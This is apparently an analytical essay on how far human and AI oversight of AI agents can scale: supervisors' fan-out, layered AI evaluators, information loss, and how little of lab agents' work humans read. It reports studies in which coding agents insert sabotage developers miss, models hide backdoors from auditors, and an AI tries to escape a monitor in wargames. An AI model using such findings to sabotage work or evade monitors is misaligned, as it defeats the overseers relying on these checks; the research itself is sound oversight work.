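In all three calculations, the span is one divided by the share of a person's time that each machine or subordinate takes. The span grows as AI reduces that share, but in Farach's model it stays below 1/f, where f is the minimum share, set by the time needed for decisions that AI can't take over.

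Even a small floor on the time each subordinate takes limits the gain from the first reduction. If each subordinate takes 10 percent of a manager's time and one percentage point of that cannot be cut, a tenfold cut in the rest raises the span from 10 to about 53. Without the floor, the span would reach 100. A second tenfold cut raises it only to about 92, close to the ceiling of 100 that the floor sets.

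Farach assumed the floors, so the important question is which decisions belong in them. If an agent can write five versions of a program overnight and test them all, the manager doesn't have to choose between them in advance, and the decision depends on computing power. The manager does have to decide before an agent sends a letter to every customer or deletes the only copy of a database, because those actions can't be undone.

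He cites a benchmark that tested AI models on forks, points where a software or research project could take different directions. The models chose correctly in 62.3 percent of cases when the deciding evidence had already appeared in the work, and in 21.0 percent when finding that evidence required substantial later work. More room to reason made little difference overall in a comparison of two models. These results support the idea that some choices are hard to automate, at least for the models tested. They are weak evidence for a permanent floor, because training and advice from earlier attempts improved the models' results. The benchmark also didn't measure how well or how quickly people choose.

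Farach proposes automating the routine work and testing whether managers still spend the same time per subordinate reviewing such decisions. He also notes that some unavoidable work doesn't limit the span. If a manager must write one report per project, however many people work on it, the report takes some of her day, but adding a subordinate doesn't make it take longer.

Xu, Hou and colleagues expect spans of control to narrow before they widen. The March 2026 version of their model starts from Garicano's and adds an AI system whose mistakes look like correct answers. Someone who knows the subject has to check every answer, and the firm can respond by hiring workers with either more or less knowledge.

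The table below covers the case in which the AI does the workers' easiest problems, using the wages and times from one of the paper's illustrations. Asking an expert a question takes half as long as solving a problem, checking an AI answer takes 40 percent as long, and redoing a wrong one takes 80 percent as long. I assume that the AI is wrong a quarter of the time and that 100 problems arrive every hour.

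| Problems the AI handles | Workers | Problems within workers' knowledge | Questions per worker per hour | Experts | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 41 | 0.59 | 30 | 3.4 |
| 45 | 82 | 50 | 0.62 | 25 | 3.25 |
| 80 | 68 | 80 | 0.29 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 90 | 64 | 90 | 0.16 | 5 | 12.8 |

At first, the AI takes over problems that workers already solved without help. The firm needs fewer workers, but the hard problems still go to the experts, so each remaining worker asks for help slightly more often and the span narrows. Later, the AI handles problems that used to be beyond the workers. The firm needs people who can check the AI's answers, so it hires workers who know at least as much as the AI does. These workers rarely need an expert, and the span widens quickly.

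The other three cases in the paper are AI that assists workers, AI that answers workers' questions in place of an expert, and AI that helps experts answer faster. In these, the span narrows at first because the firm can manage with less knowledgeable workers, who ask more questions. The same effect appears in the model without AI. With the wages from the table, cutting the time per question from 80 to 50 percent of a problem's length narrows the span from 3.6 to 3.4, because the firm hires workers who can solve 41 percent of problems instead of 65. A much larger cut, to 20 percent, widens the span to 6.0.

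The model does produce a contraction, but in these examples it is small enough that a firm might never notice it. Still, Xu, Hou and colleagues identify an effect that a simple extrapolation misses. When AI removes the easy part of a job, the remaining cases are harder, and each person or machine that handles them may need more attention than before. This doesn't contradict Farach's model, which keeps the subordinates and their work the same while the AI improves.

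The assumption that people check everything matters more for AI evaluation. With the numbers above, checking an answer and occasionally redoing it takes 60% as long as doing the work by hand, so a worker who did nothing else would get through only 1.7 times as many problems as before. A high fan-out therefore requires leaving most of the work unchecked by people.

### Running several AI agents at once

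No good estimate of the limit exists yet for language-model agents. Tomašev and colleagues call it "crucial to establish" one but give no number. They do list properties of tasks that should affect the limit. A mathematical proof that software can check needs little human time, while open-ended research needs labor-intensive oversight. A drafted email can wait for review, but an agent that sends email may need a person to review it first. In the fan-out formula, the difference between proofs and research affects interaction time, and the difference between drafting and sending affects neglect time.

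Developers who use coding agents have found by trial and error how many they can supervise at once. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at a Microsoft research organization who regularly run several agents at the same time. Eight of them usually ran three. Their individual maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one person who described handing small, isolated issues to 20 cloud sessions. The invitation had asked for people with extensive experience of running more than two agents, so these numbers are weak evidence about developers in general. Practitioners quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) also mention three to eight, and one of them saves one- to two-hour agent tasks for times when he is distracted.

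These figures are close to the plateau for simulated robots and the range for drones. The similarity shows little, because the developers reported how many agents they run, not how many they oversee well. Developers can run more agents by not reviewing what they do, as in the "YOLO mode, where everything gets approved by default" that a practitioner in the same collection describes. This lets a developer ignore each agent for longer but doesn't make the agent more reliable. As *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* points out, people supervise according to what they believe an agent can do, so someone who trusts fallible agents too much will feel able to supervise more of them.

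A person supervising five agents cannot read everything they write, and would fall behind even one. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, while an average adult reads about five. They also cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 percent failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted, mostly because they reviewed the code very little. Even with explicit warnings, 56 percent accepted the malicious code.

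A robot's neglect time also has no obvious equivalent here. Suppose an agent works for an hour and its changes take 15 minutes to review, which gives a fan-out of (60 + 15) / 15 = 5. A better agent might work for eight hours without help. If it delivers eight times as many changes and each takes as long to review as before, the review takes two hours and the fan-out is still (480 + 120) / 120 = 5. Greater autonomy raises the fan-out only if review time grows more slowly than the time the agent works alone. This could happen if the agent makes fewer mistakes and the reviewer checks only a sample of its work, or if tests do part of the checking.

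Long and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 16 developers did short coding tasks with and without a new tool for supervising parallel agents. The tool helps plan which tasks depend on each other, keeps a log, and shows on one screen which agents are waiting for input. With it, developers completed 63 percent more tickets (small assigned tasks) per hour and ran about one more agent at peak. They also said it took less effort to keep track of the work. Fourteen of the 16 preferred the tool to their usual setup, but the developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent.

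As in the drone results, output rose without a matching gain in the ability to intervene. The experiment can't show where the limit lies, because the developers chose how many agents to run. Someone who runs four may be better at supervising than someone who runs two, or have easier tasks, or care less about mistakes.

To find out, researchers would have to set the number of machines each person supervises, as in the drone study. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with language-model agents. Researchers could give each participant two, four or eight agents with similar tasks, plant errors in some of the agents' work, and count how many the participant catches. If they also counted finished tickets, they could see how much of any extra output came from checking less.

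## How far can AI evaluators fan out, and how many layers are then needed?

A developer can increase the fan-out of AI evaluation by running more copies of an evaluator, each judging one output at a time, or by giving a single evaluator many outputs at once. Money and computing power limit the number of copies. The context window, the amount of text a language model can take in at one time, limits how many outputs a single evaluator can judge together, and the evaluator's accuracy may suffer well before the window is full.

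Running more copies of an AI evaluator does little by itself to help the people at the top. If a million copies each judge one output, they produce a million verdicts, far more than ten people can read. Ordinary software can count the verdicts, but nobody can learn what went wrong from a count of 1,200 failures. For that, some evaluator has to read many verdicts together and report on them, so the number of layers depends on how much one evaluator can take in at once.

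### What a judgment costs

An experiment in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) gives a rough price for one judgment. An AI manager reviewed another model's code changes two or three times per task and used about 3,000 tokens in total, or 1,000 to 1,500 per review. At a hypothetical price of five dollars per million tokens, each review would cost less than a cent, and a million reviews a day would cost $5,000 to $7,500.

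Prices differ a lot between models, and a long record of an agent's work costs many times as much to judge as a short code change. But the cost rises only in proportion to the number of evaluator copies, so judging every output twice costs a developer twice as much.

Much of that money is spent sending the same instructions with every request. Developers can reduce this repetition by batching, which means putting many items into one prompt and asking for a verdict on each. In *Judged in Company* (2026), Xie and Alanwar cite a finding by Pipal and colleagues that batches of 25 to 100 items cut token costs by more than 80 percent and lose less than two points of accuracy. These figures favor batching, but accuracy is not the only thing that matters.

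### Many outputs in one prompt

Xie and Alanwar tested whether a verdict on one item depends on the other items in the prompt. They had language models judge the same 2,000 items several times, in different random batches of 25. The models judged whether social-media comments were harmful, whether students' short answers were correct, and how many stars a review deserved.

When five small models (with 4 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) judged comments and student answers, placing an item in a new random batch changed 11 to 22 percent of their decisions. Trivial changes, such as rewording the instructions, affected fewer decisions, by 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points. One model graded a correct answer about organisms' range of tolerance as correct alone, partly correct in two batches, and correct in a third, with high confidence each time.

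Meanwhile, agreement with human labels over the whole set hardly changed, which is possible because batching raises some scores and lowers others, and the changes cancel out in the average. Individual decisions are more sensitive, since a small change in score can flip any item close to the line between two verdicts. In Xie and Alanwar's statistical model, a change of batch that accounts for 1 percent of the variation in the underlying scores flips 4.5 percent of the decisions, and one that accounts for 10 percent flips 14.4 percent.

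Majority voting doesn't eliminate the effect of batching on verdicts. The majority verdict from 15 random batches differed from the verdict on the same item judged alone in 8.4 to 17.8 percent of cases. This shows that batching shifts verdicts in a consistent direction as well as scattering them, though it doesn't prove that the single-item verdict is right. The items' texts and the model's own earlier verdicts both contribute to the effect.

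So batching is probably fine for estimating how many comments are harmful this month. It is worse for choosing which comments a person should look at, because an arbitrary change in one decision can hide an important case. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one at a time and avoiding most of the extra computation with a cached prefix, which lets the system process the shared instructions once and reuse the result. Batching also changes fewer decisions on easier tasks and with larger models. Only 2.9 to 3.9 percent of decisions changed for star ratings, and four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters changed 6 to 15 percent of their decisions on the two harder tasks. The strongest commercial models may do better, but the experiment didn't include them.

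An evaluator can also be overloaded by a single output if it has to check many criteria at once. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that combining the criteria in one request, rather than asking about each separately, lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller of the two judges (3 billion parameters) became more lenient. It recognized more of the criteria that the work met, but also passed more that the work failed. The effects on the 20-billion-parameter judge were smaller.

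Longer prompts can also make AI judges less accurate. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on prompts of about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, each with a long text and two candidate answers. At 4,000 tokens, Kev-4B, a small decision model, chose the better answer 78 percent of the time, about as often as much larger judges did. Its accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points at 8,000 tokens, and it got only four of nine right at 64,000. GPT-5.6 stayed at around 81 percent throughout, although the sample contained only 17 cases at 64,000 tokens.

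The results for GPT-5.6 suggest that length alone need not hurt a strong judge. If an email and its answer take up 500 tokens, 128 such pairs would fit in 64,000 tokens. But these tests asked for one choice about one long text. A judge that does this well could still mix up 128 separate emails or treat them inconsistently, as the models in the batching experiment did.

Records of agents' work seem to be harder to judge than long documents. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked judges to pick the better of two attempts at a task, each with the agent's messages, its use of software tools and the results. All three families of judges had trouble, and accuracy fell sharply on long attempts. Length may not fully explain the drop, because long attempts tend to involve more complicated plans. Two human annotators also agreed less often about complex planning than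 about whether an agent had properly refused a harmful request.

Some records are too large for a judge to take in one request. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) evaluates agents that operate a computer, sometimes over hundreds of steps, by sending the whole record to a judge at once. Several models returned errors about the size of the request, the number of images or the context window. Cutting the material to fit is a poor remedy. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), judges were less accurate on all three benchmarks when part of the prompt was cut, and those with short context windows were often affected most.

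### AI managers of AI workers

Besides collecting verdicts, an evaluator above the bottom layer may have to decide what to look into, send other models to find out, and interpret their answers, as a manager does. Liu tested this arrangement on 200 real software problems, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an expensive manager and GPT-5-mini as a cheap worker. The manager could read reports but not the code.

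| Arrangement | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Sonnet plans and reviews, GPT-5-mini does the work | 124 of 200 |
| Sonnet works alone | 120 of 200 |
| Sonnet only reviews, GPT-5-mini does the work | 106 of 199 |
| GPT-5-mini works alone | 101 of 200 |

The full arrangement did about as well as Sonnet alone while using about 6,600 of the expensive model's tokens per problem instead of 30,000, though it also used about 60,000 tokens from the cheaper model. A manager that only reviewed finished work helped much less, which is a concern for evaluation hierarchies, where most of the work is reviewing. But the experiment measured only whether the final program worked, so we can't tell how many faults the reviewer noticed but the worker failed to fix.

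Liu also had GPT-5-mini manage other copies of itself. On a subset of 50 problems, this arrangement solved 42 percent, while a single copy solved 44 percent. Liu concludes that managers need to be more capable than their workers, but the difference is only one problem. That is too small to show that a manager no better than its workers does harm, though there is also no sign that it helps.

Liu's AI manager could assign at most three investigations per round, for up to three rounds. In an early run without this cap, it created 317 investigations for one problem and crashed the system. Investigations beyond the first three or four rarely changed the plan but cost as much as the earlier ones. The workers also had to send summaries, because the manager's context window couldn't hold the full contents of every file they read. The manager's span of control was narrower than Urwick's limit of five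 or six for human managers, mainly because one software problem needs only a few investigations.

Larger teams of machines can benefit from middle managers. Ji, Hyun and Chen (2026), in *Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI*, tested teams of up to 50 simulated firefighters, bulldozers, drones and helicopters against wildfires. Their system, ORCH, builds a hierarchy for each mission. Some managers divide up tasks that can be done at the same time, and others order tasks that must be done in sequence, such as finding the fire before flying in a crew. Human-designed hierarchies scored 64 percent higher on average than four earlier systems, and those designed by language models scored 44 percent higher.

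Ji and colleagues argue that a single manager gets overloaded as the team grows because it has to track every worker and every task. That may well be right, but ORCH differs from the earlier systems in how it matches managers to tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra layers. An experiment that varied only the number of agents per manager would be more informative.

### Counting the layers

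Suppose that every evaluator condenses s items into one report. The bottom layer judges N outputs and writes N/s reports about them. The next layer condenses those into N/s² reports, and after L layers, N/s^L reports reach the people at the top. If each report takes them as long as one careful judgment, they can keep up when this number is no larger than their review capacity, H. So L layers are enough when

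s^L ≥ N/H

The insurance office with 125 clerks fits this rule. The director can handle five managers, and 125/5 = 25 = 5², so the office needs two layers between her and the clerks. Farach uses the same logic for firms, but his formula also counts the top manager as a layer.

The AI developer with a million outputs and room for 500 human judgments a day has N/H = 2,000. The table shows how many layers it needs for different values of s, and how much information would survive if each layer's reports kept 90 percent of what mattered from the level below.

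| Items per report (s) | Layers needed | Reports reaching people per day | Outputs behind each report | Information kept at 90% per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 320 | 3,125 | 59% |
| 10 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 | 66% |
| 100 | 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 81% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 500 | 2,000 | 90% |

The first increases in how many items an evaluator can condense into one report remove the most layers. Going from five items to 100 removes three layers, while going from 100 to 2,000 removes only one more. At 100 items per report, two layers would still be enough if the volume of outputs grew fivefold.

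Wide fan-out does not change how much detail the people at the top have to miss. They can read at most 500 reports about a million outputs, so each report has to cover at least 2,000 outputs on average, whether it passed through one layer or five. A 500-word report then has a quarter of a word for each output. That leaves plenty of room to describe three outputs that went badly wrong, if the evaluators noticed them, but the people at the top will not read about a slight fault in every tenth output if no evaluator thought it worth mentioning.

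Extra layers also take little compute. With five items per report, the upper layers read about 250,000 reports a day, on top of the million outputs that the bottom layer judges. With 100 items per report, they read about 10,000. Firms, by contrast, save salaries by removing layers. In the model in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026), firms that adopt AI end up with fewer levels and wider spans of control because this minimizes their costs. This result assumes that the cost of AI rises with capability no faster than the cost of people rises with skill. A developer that already runs AI evaluators at every level has much less to save by removing a layer, and would do so mainly to lose less information.

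### What gets lost between layers

The last column of the table follows a model from the economist Oliver Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). Williamson thought control loss kept firms from growing forever. In his model, a subordinate carries out only a fraction α of a superior's intentions. If α is the same at every step, αⁿ of the original intentions remains after n steps. With an α of 0.9, that is 81 percent after two steps and 59 percent after five.

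*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes at length Williamson's argument, which relied on Frederic Bartlett's psychological experiments. In these, people passed a story or a drawing along a chain. Names and numbers rarely survived, and conclusions were sometimes reversed, yet participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. In one chain, 18 people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl became a recognizable cat. Williamson stressed that such losses occur even if everyone in the firm wants the same thing.

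Control loss limits a firm's size because every employee costs money. Each additional level multiplies the workforce, and roughly the wage bill, by the span s, but it multiplies useful output only by αs. Eventually, another level costs more than it earns. An evaluation hierarchy has no such limit, because its upper layers cost almost nothing and lost information isn't recorded as an expense. A developer could therefore keep adding layers long after the reports at the top had become largely uninformative.

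Other economists, Marris and Mueller, disputed how quickly losses build up. They argued in 1980 that effective monitoring could keep errors in check, so that firms could grow without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because no copy can be more faithful than the copy it came from. They are right about a chain in which each person hears only from the one before. But an AI evaluator in the fourth layer doesn't have to rely on the third layer's reports if it can open the original outputs. Bartlett's eighteenth participant couldn't do this because he never saw the original owl. Spot checks of the originals at each layer should therefore keep losses below Williamson's figures, at least for the outputs that some evaluator reopens.

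Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also dismiss Calvo and Wellisz's result about unannounced checks, citing a mathematical refutation from 1981. In any case, that result concerns employees' effort, not the accuracy of their reports.

More seriously, the last column is calculated as if a report on 2,000 items loses no more information than a report on five, which makes flattening look better than it probably is. Williamson gave two reasons why the top executive knows less as a firm grows. Information must pass through one more level, and the executive, who was already busy, must give up detail about the old parts of the firm to learn about the new ones. The constant α captures only the loss from the extra level.

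The following calculation for the running example is not from Williamson or any other published model. Suppose that the share a report keeps falls with the number of items it condenses, as s^(−k), where a larger k means a faster loss. After L layers the share is

(s^(−k))^L = (s^L)^(−k)

If the developer chooses s so that s^L is exactly 2,000, this equals 2000^(−k) for any number of layers. With k = 0.1, one layer that condenses 2,000 items into each report keeps 47 percent. Two layers that each condense about 45 items keep 68 percent each, or about 47 percent overall. Using fewer layers doesn't reduce the loss, because the loss depends only on the total compression, which the people's limited time makes unavoidable.

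Other assumptions favor either fewer layers or more. If every report also garbles a fixed share of the information, however few items it covers, fewer layers are better. More layers are better if evaluators handle a moderate number of items well but do much worse beyond that. For example, suppose an evaluator keeps 95 percent of the information when it condenses 45 items but only 50 percent when it condenses 2,000. For about 2,000 items, two layers would then keep about 90 percent of the information, while one layer would keep 50 percent.

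The number of layers needed probably depends on how well the evaluator handles long prompts. GPT-5.6 was about as accurate at 64,000 tokens as at 4,000, which suggests it could work with fewer layers. Kev-4B lost so much accuracy at 8,000 tokens that it would need a narrow fan-out and many layers. This evidence is only suggestive, because both models were choosing between two answers rather than summarizing. A direct test would plant one serious fault among 10, 100 or 1,000 outputs and count how often the evaluator reports it.

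### Why more evaluators can't remove all delay

Layers also add delay. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modelled managers as processors of limited capacity and worked out how quickly an organization with a given number of managers can turn incoming information into a decision.

Van Zandt (1994), in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, explains the idea with the task of finding the largest of eight numbers. One person needs seven comparisons, one after another. Four people need only three rounds, because each can compare one pair, then two of them can compare the winners, and then one can make the last comparison. A fifth person would have nothing to do. With enough people, n numbers take log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so a million numbers take 20 rounds and a billion take 30. Van Zandt and Radner (1996), in *Real-Time Decentralized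 Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, state that in general the delay grows at least in proportion to log n, no matter how many managers are available.

If AI evaluators finish each round in seconds or minutes, 20 rounds take little time compared with the day a report may wait for a person to read it. The delay matters more if the outputs are actions, because an agent that sends payments can do a lot of damage while reports about its first mistake pass through five layers.

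Wider fan-out could even lengthen the delay. If an evaluator reads items one at a time and each takes one unit of time, each layer adds s units. Five layers with five items per report then take 25 units, two layers with 100 take 200, and a single layer with 2,000 takes 2,000. Language models process the text in a prompt largely in parallel, so the real differences should be smaller, though a model that writes a separate verdict on each item still writes them one after another.

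According to Van Zandt, the most efficient hierarchies in Radner's model have some managers who report to superiors several ranks above them, and all managers, including those near the top, process the same amount of raw data. Senior managers who processed no raw data would be idle until the first reports arrived. Evaluators in upper layers therefore have a reason to review some original outputs themselves, besides guarding against control loss.

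Reports can also be out of date. Van Zandt and Radner consider an organization that must make a new decision every period as conditions change. A manager can't look at new data while she reads a subordinate's report. In one of their examples, conditions change so quickly that a report is always worth less than a fresh observation, so a single manager should make each decision alone, even if additional managers cost nothing. They compare this to someone who would rather read today's newspaper than listen to a summary of the past five days' news.

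Van Zandt shows how an extra layer can still help, in a model where a head office divides resources among shops. With 1,024 shops and no divisions, the head office decides using data that are 14 periods old. If 32 division offices each look after 32 shops, the head office's data are 18 periods old, but each division can react faster, reallocating resources among its own shops using data only nine periods old. In AI evaluation, this would mean letting evaluators near the bottom stop an agent on their own authority and tell people afterwards.

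### When evaluators are weaker than what they judge

All these calculations assume that an evaluator can recognize a bad output when it reads one. If a system is more capable than its evaluators, it may produce faults that they can't see. Adding more copies of an evaluator doesn't help much in that case, because copies of the same model tend to miss the same faults.

More layers might help if each evaluator is only a little weaker than the system it checks. People could start with a weak AI system that they trust, use it to oversee a stronger one, and then trust the stronger one to oversee a still stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested scalable oversight. It resembles the chain of helpers in recursive reward modeling. These layers are meant to bridge a gap in ability, so they could be needed even when there are few outputs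 to check.

Engels and colleagues estimate the chance that such a chain works by having language models play games. A Guard tries to keep control, and a Houdini tries to escape it. They rate the models on the Elo scale from chess, separately as Guards and as Houdinis. The chance that a Guard wins is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G and E_H are the ratings of the two players in that game. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50 percent chance, and a Guard that is 400 points behind has a 9 percent chance.

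Next, they compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They expected skill in a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off when the model plays perfectly. A simple counting game showed this pattern. For the four games about oversight, they estimated how steeply skill rises with general ability and calculated how a chain of Guards would do against a Houdini whose general ability is 400 points above the first Guard's.

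| Game | Guard | Houdini | More capable models | Estimated success of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers who vote to eliminate a suspect | A killer hidden among them | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge who can't see the source text | Two debaters with opposite answers | Only the judge improves | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor of a program | A programmer who hides a fault in it | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
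| Wargames | A monitor at a fictional AI company | The company's AI, which tries to escape | The monitor improves, the AI hardly does | 9.4% |

These numbers are discouraging, and they get worse against stronger Houdinis. Debate's higher figure of 51.7 percent is barely better than chance, because a judge who picks an answer at random is right half the time.

They already include the best number of steps for each game. Adding steps makes each one easier, but every step has to succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose that Guards have an advantage of 600 points over Houdinis of the same general ability, and that both sides improve equally fast. A Guard that faces a Houdini with 400 points more general ability in a single step has a 200-point advantage and wins 76 percent of the time. In two steps of 200 points each, the Guard wins 91 percent of the time at each step, or 83 percent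 overall. The overall chance is 82 percent with three steps and 80 percent with four.

If Guards have no advantage at equal ability, one step is best, but its chance of success is only 9 percent, compared with 6 percent for two steps. Engels and colleagues show that if the Guards' advantage is overwhelming, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of difference in ability. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number rises with the gap in ability. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, but one is best for larger gaps because the Houdinis improve faster than the Guards.

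As with control loss, the shares that survive each layer multiply. Adding layers helps if the reliability gained from making each step smaller outweighs the extra chances to fail. Before choosing the number of steps, a developer therefore needs to measure how much more reliable an evaluator becomes when the system it checks is closer to its own level.

The percentages deserve less confidence than the reasoning. The models played only single steps, and the chains are extrapolations that treat the steps as independent. In a real chain, a bad system that slips past the first Guard becomes the second Guard, and it might let the next bad system through. The Houdinis were also told to deceive, and deception under instruction may be easier or harder to detect than deception learned in training. In Backdoor Code, more capable models did better mainly because more of their faulty programs worked as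 intended, and their working backdoors were no harder for Guards to spot.

Success in a single chain may not be enough either. Engels and colleagues point out that if developers have to repeat the process for new systems, the chance of never failing shrinks each time. If each attempt has a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed falls below half after seven attempts.

People take part directly only at the start of such a chain, where they decide whether to trust the first Guard. In the two-step example with a 600-point advantage, if people made the first step completely reliable, the overall chance of success would rise from 83 to 91 percent. The remaining risk comes from the second step, where one AI system oversees another.

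## What share of the judgments do people still see?

With a review capacity of H judgments a day and a bottom layer that makes N, the people at the top are limited to

coverage ≤ H / N

Layers and fan-out affect coverage only through the time that people spend reading reports. The developer with a million outputs a day has room for 500 human judgments. With one layer that condenses 2,000 outputs into each report, the 500 reports take up the whole day, and coverage is zero. With two layers that each condense 100 items, people read 100 reports and have time for 400 outputs, or 0.04 percent. A third such layer would leave one report to read and time for 499 outputs. More layers can therefore bring coverage closer to 0.05 percent, but exceeding that requires more reviewers, quicker judgments or fewer outputs.

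If three AI evaluators judge each output instead of one, the number of judgments triples and coverage seems to fall by two thirds, even though people look at just as many outputs as before. In that case it makes more sense to count outputs rather than judgments.

### Three ways of seeing a case

The employee at the chatbot company opens ten of the day's 10,000 answers, or 0.1 percent. The page she reads in the morning might describe another 40, or 0.4 percent, and include a failure rate of 2 percent for all 10,000. Only the ten she opened count toward coverage, because those are the only ones where she could notice that a grader was wrong. If the graders wrongly passed an answer, it is counted as a pass in the failure rate.

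AI companies often use "coverage" to mean the share of activity that an AI monitor checks. OpenAI stated in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9 percent of its internal coding agents' traffic, with the rest coming mainly from unusual or local setups. The monitor was one of OpenAI's most capable models. The 99.9 percent figure does not measure how much of the traffic people read.

### How training came to need fewer human judgments

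The reward model of Christiano and colleagues still needed human feedback on a small share of the agent's behavior. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reduced the human share to zero for one kind of judgment, the comparisons used to train a chatbot to be harmless. Developers had until then paid people to compare pairs of answers and choose the less harmful one. Bai and colleagues instead wrote a list of principles and had a language model make the comparisons, so people influenced them only through the principles. People still compared answers for helpfulness, and they compared the finished models in tests.

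These examples concern training, where a person's verdict on one answer affects how the model answers many other questions. But when people review work that a company is about to use, such as a code change, they learn little about the next piece of work.

### A software company that doubled its output

The best evidence on how the share of judgments people see changes as volume grows comes from one software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026, using the company's records of 196,212 pull requests.

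The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. More people were also writing code, so the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

He and colleagues counted a pull request as reviewed by a human only if someone other than its author had reviewed it. They first had to filter out bots, which wrote about half of all comments. They also separated reviews in which a person wrote at least one comment from silent approvals. The table combines the shares they found with the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025. The counts are approximate because they are based on the assumption that the shares and the volume have the same starting point.

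| Pull requests with | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| A comment written by a human | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

People at this company did more reviewing than before, including more reviews with comments, but the number of pull requests grew faster, so the share they reviewed fell. The number that no other person reviewed rose about ninefold. Each reviewer's capacity hardly changed. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer can approve without comment after reading carefully or without reading at all, so people carefully reviewed at most 68 percent of pull requests.

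Reviews with comments got slower. Before the surge, nine in ten pull requests that received one were finished within about 63 hours. That time rose to a peak of 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its code through these reviews, and late in the study it began automatically approving some pull requests after only an AI review.

When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month and adjusted for size, they found that those the company labeled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. The AI-written ones took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to a decision. The decline in coverage seems to have come from the volume of code, regardless of whether a person or AI wrote it.

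*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined public code from 224 organizations that develop AI. Another person formally reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and this rate stayed flat. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting by contributor eliminated the gap. This suggests that most of the gap came from a small number of prolific people whose code gets less review.

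The rate was much lower for "fleet operators" (people who run many agents), falling below 30 percent. However, their rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, when the researchers could not detect AI use in any pull request. Fleet operators may be developers whose work other people review less anyway, for instance because they own the project.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality when the software company reviewed less. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one declined slightly, and AI-written changes were followed by the author's fixes no more often than by the author's new features. These crude measures miss defects that nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain, and developers may have used AI mostly for safer changes. The evidence also comes from only one company, which had no limit on its spending on AI tools, though this makes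 it a good place to study what happens when writing code gets cheap.

Anthropic appears to have the same problem. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that human code review had become the constraint on the company's software development by mid-2026.

### Agents inside AI laboratories

Published figures on human review are far smaller for the agents that AI laboratories use internally. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that about 1,000 conversations out of tens of millions went to people. It did not give a share, but if "tens of millions" means 10 to 100 million, the share is between 0.001 and 0.01 percent. An AI monitor chose the conversations, and more severe cases were supposed to reach a person within 30 minutes.

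In September 2026, Anthropic published figures for August. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. One automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it analyzed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions. Another system looks at activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. The 50 or so highest-priority cases each week go to people.

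People see about one flagged transcript in 2,000, or 0.05 percent. This matches the coverage in the invented example with a million outputs, but here the percentage is of flagged transcripts only. Coverage through flagging must be lower, because it would also have to include the transcripts that the system didn't flag. Mint doesn't give the total number of transcripts, and the number of decisions is only a rough substitute because one transcript can contain many decisions. Fifty cases a week come to about 220 in August. If each contained 1,000 decisions, people would have seen the context of about 0.02 percent of all decisions that month.

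If the 50 cases a week were spread evenly over the 30,000 agents' places on the platform, each place would come up once every 600 weeks, or about every eleven and a half years.

People at Anthropic see more of the agents' work than the 50 cases that a safety monitor sends up, because employees also read work that they asked for and want to use. In the same set of figures, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, which means that it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude collaborates with employees on about 90 percent of their work. But a person can supervise a task without reading the transcript, and none of these figures measure how often anyone reads one.

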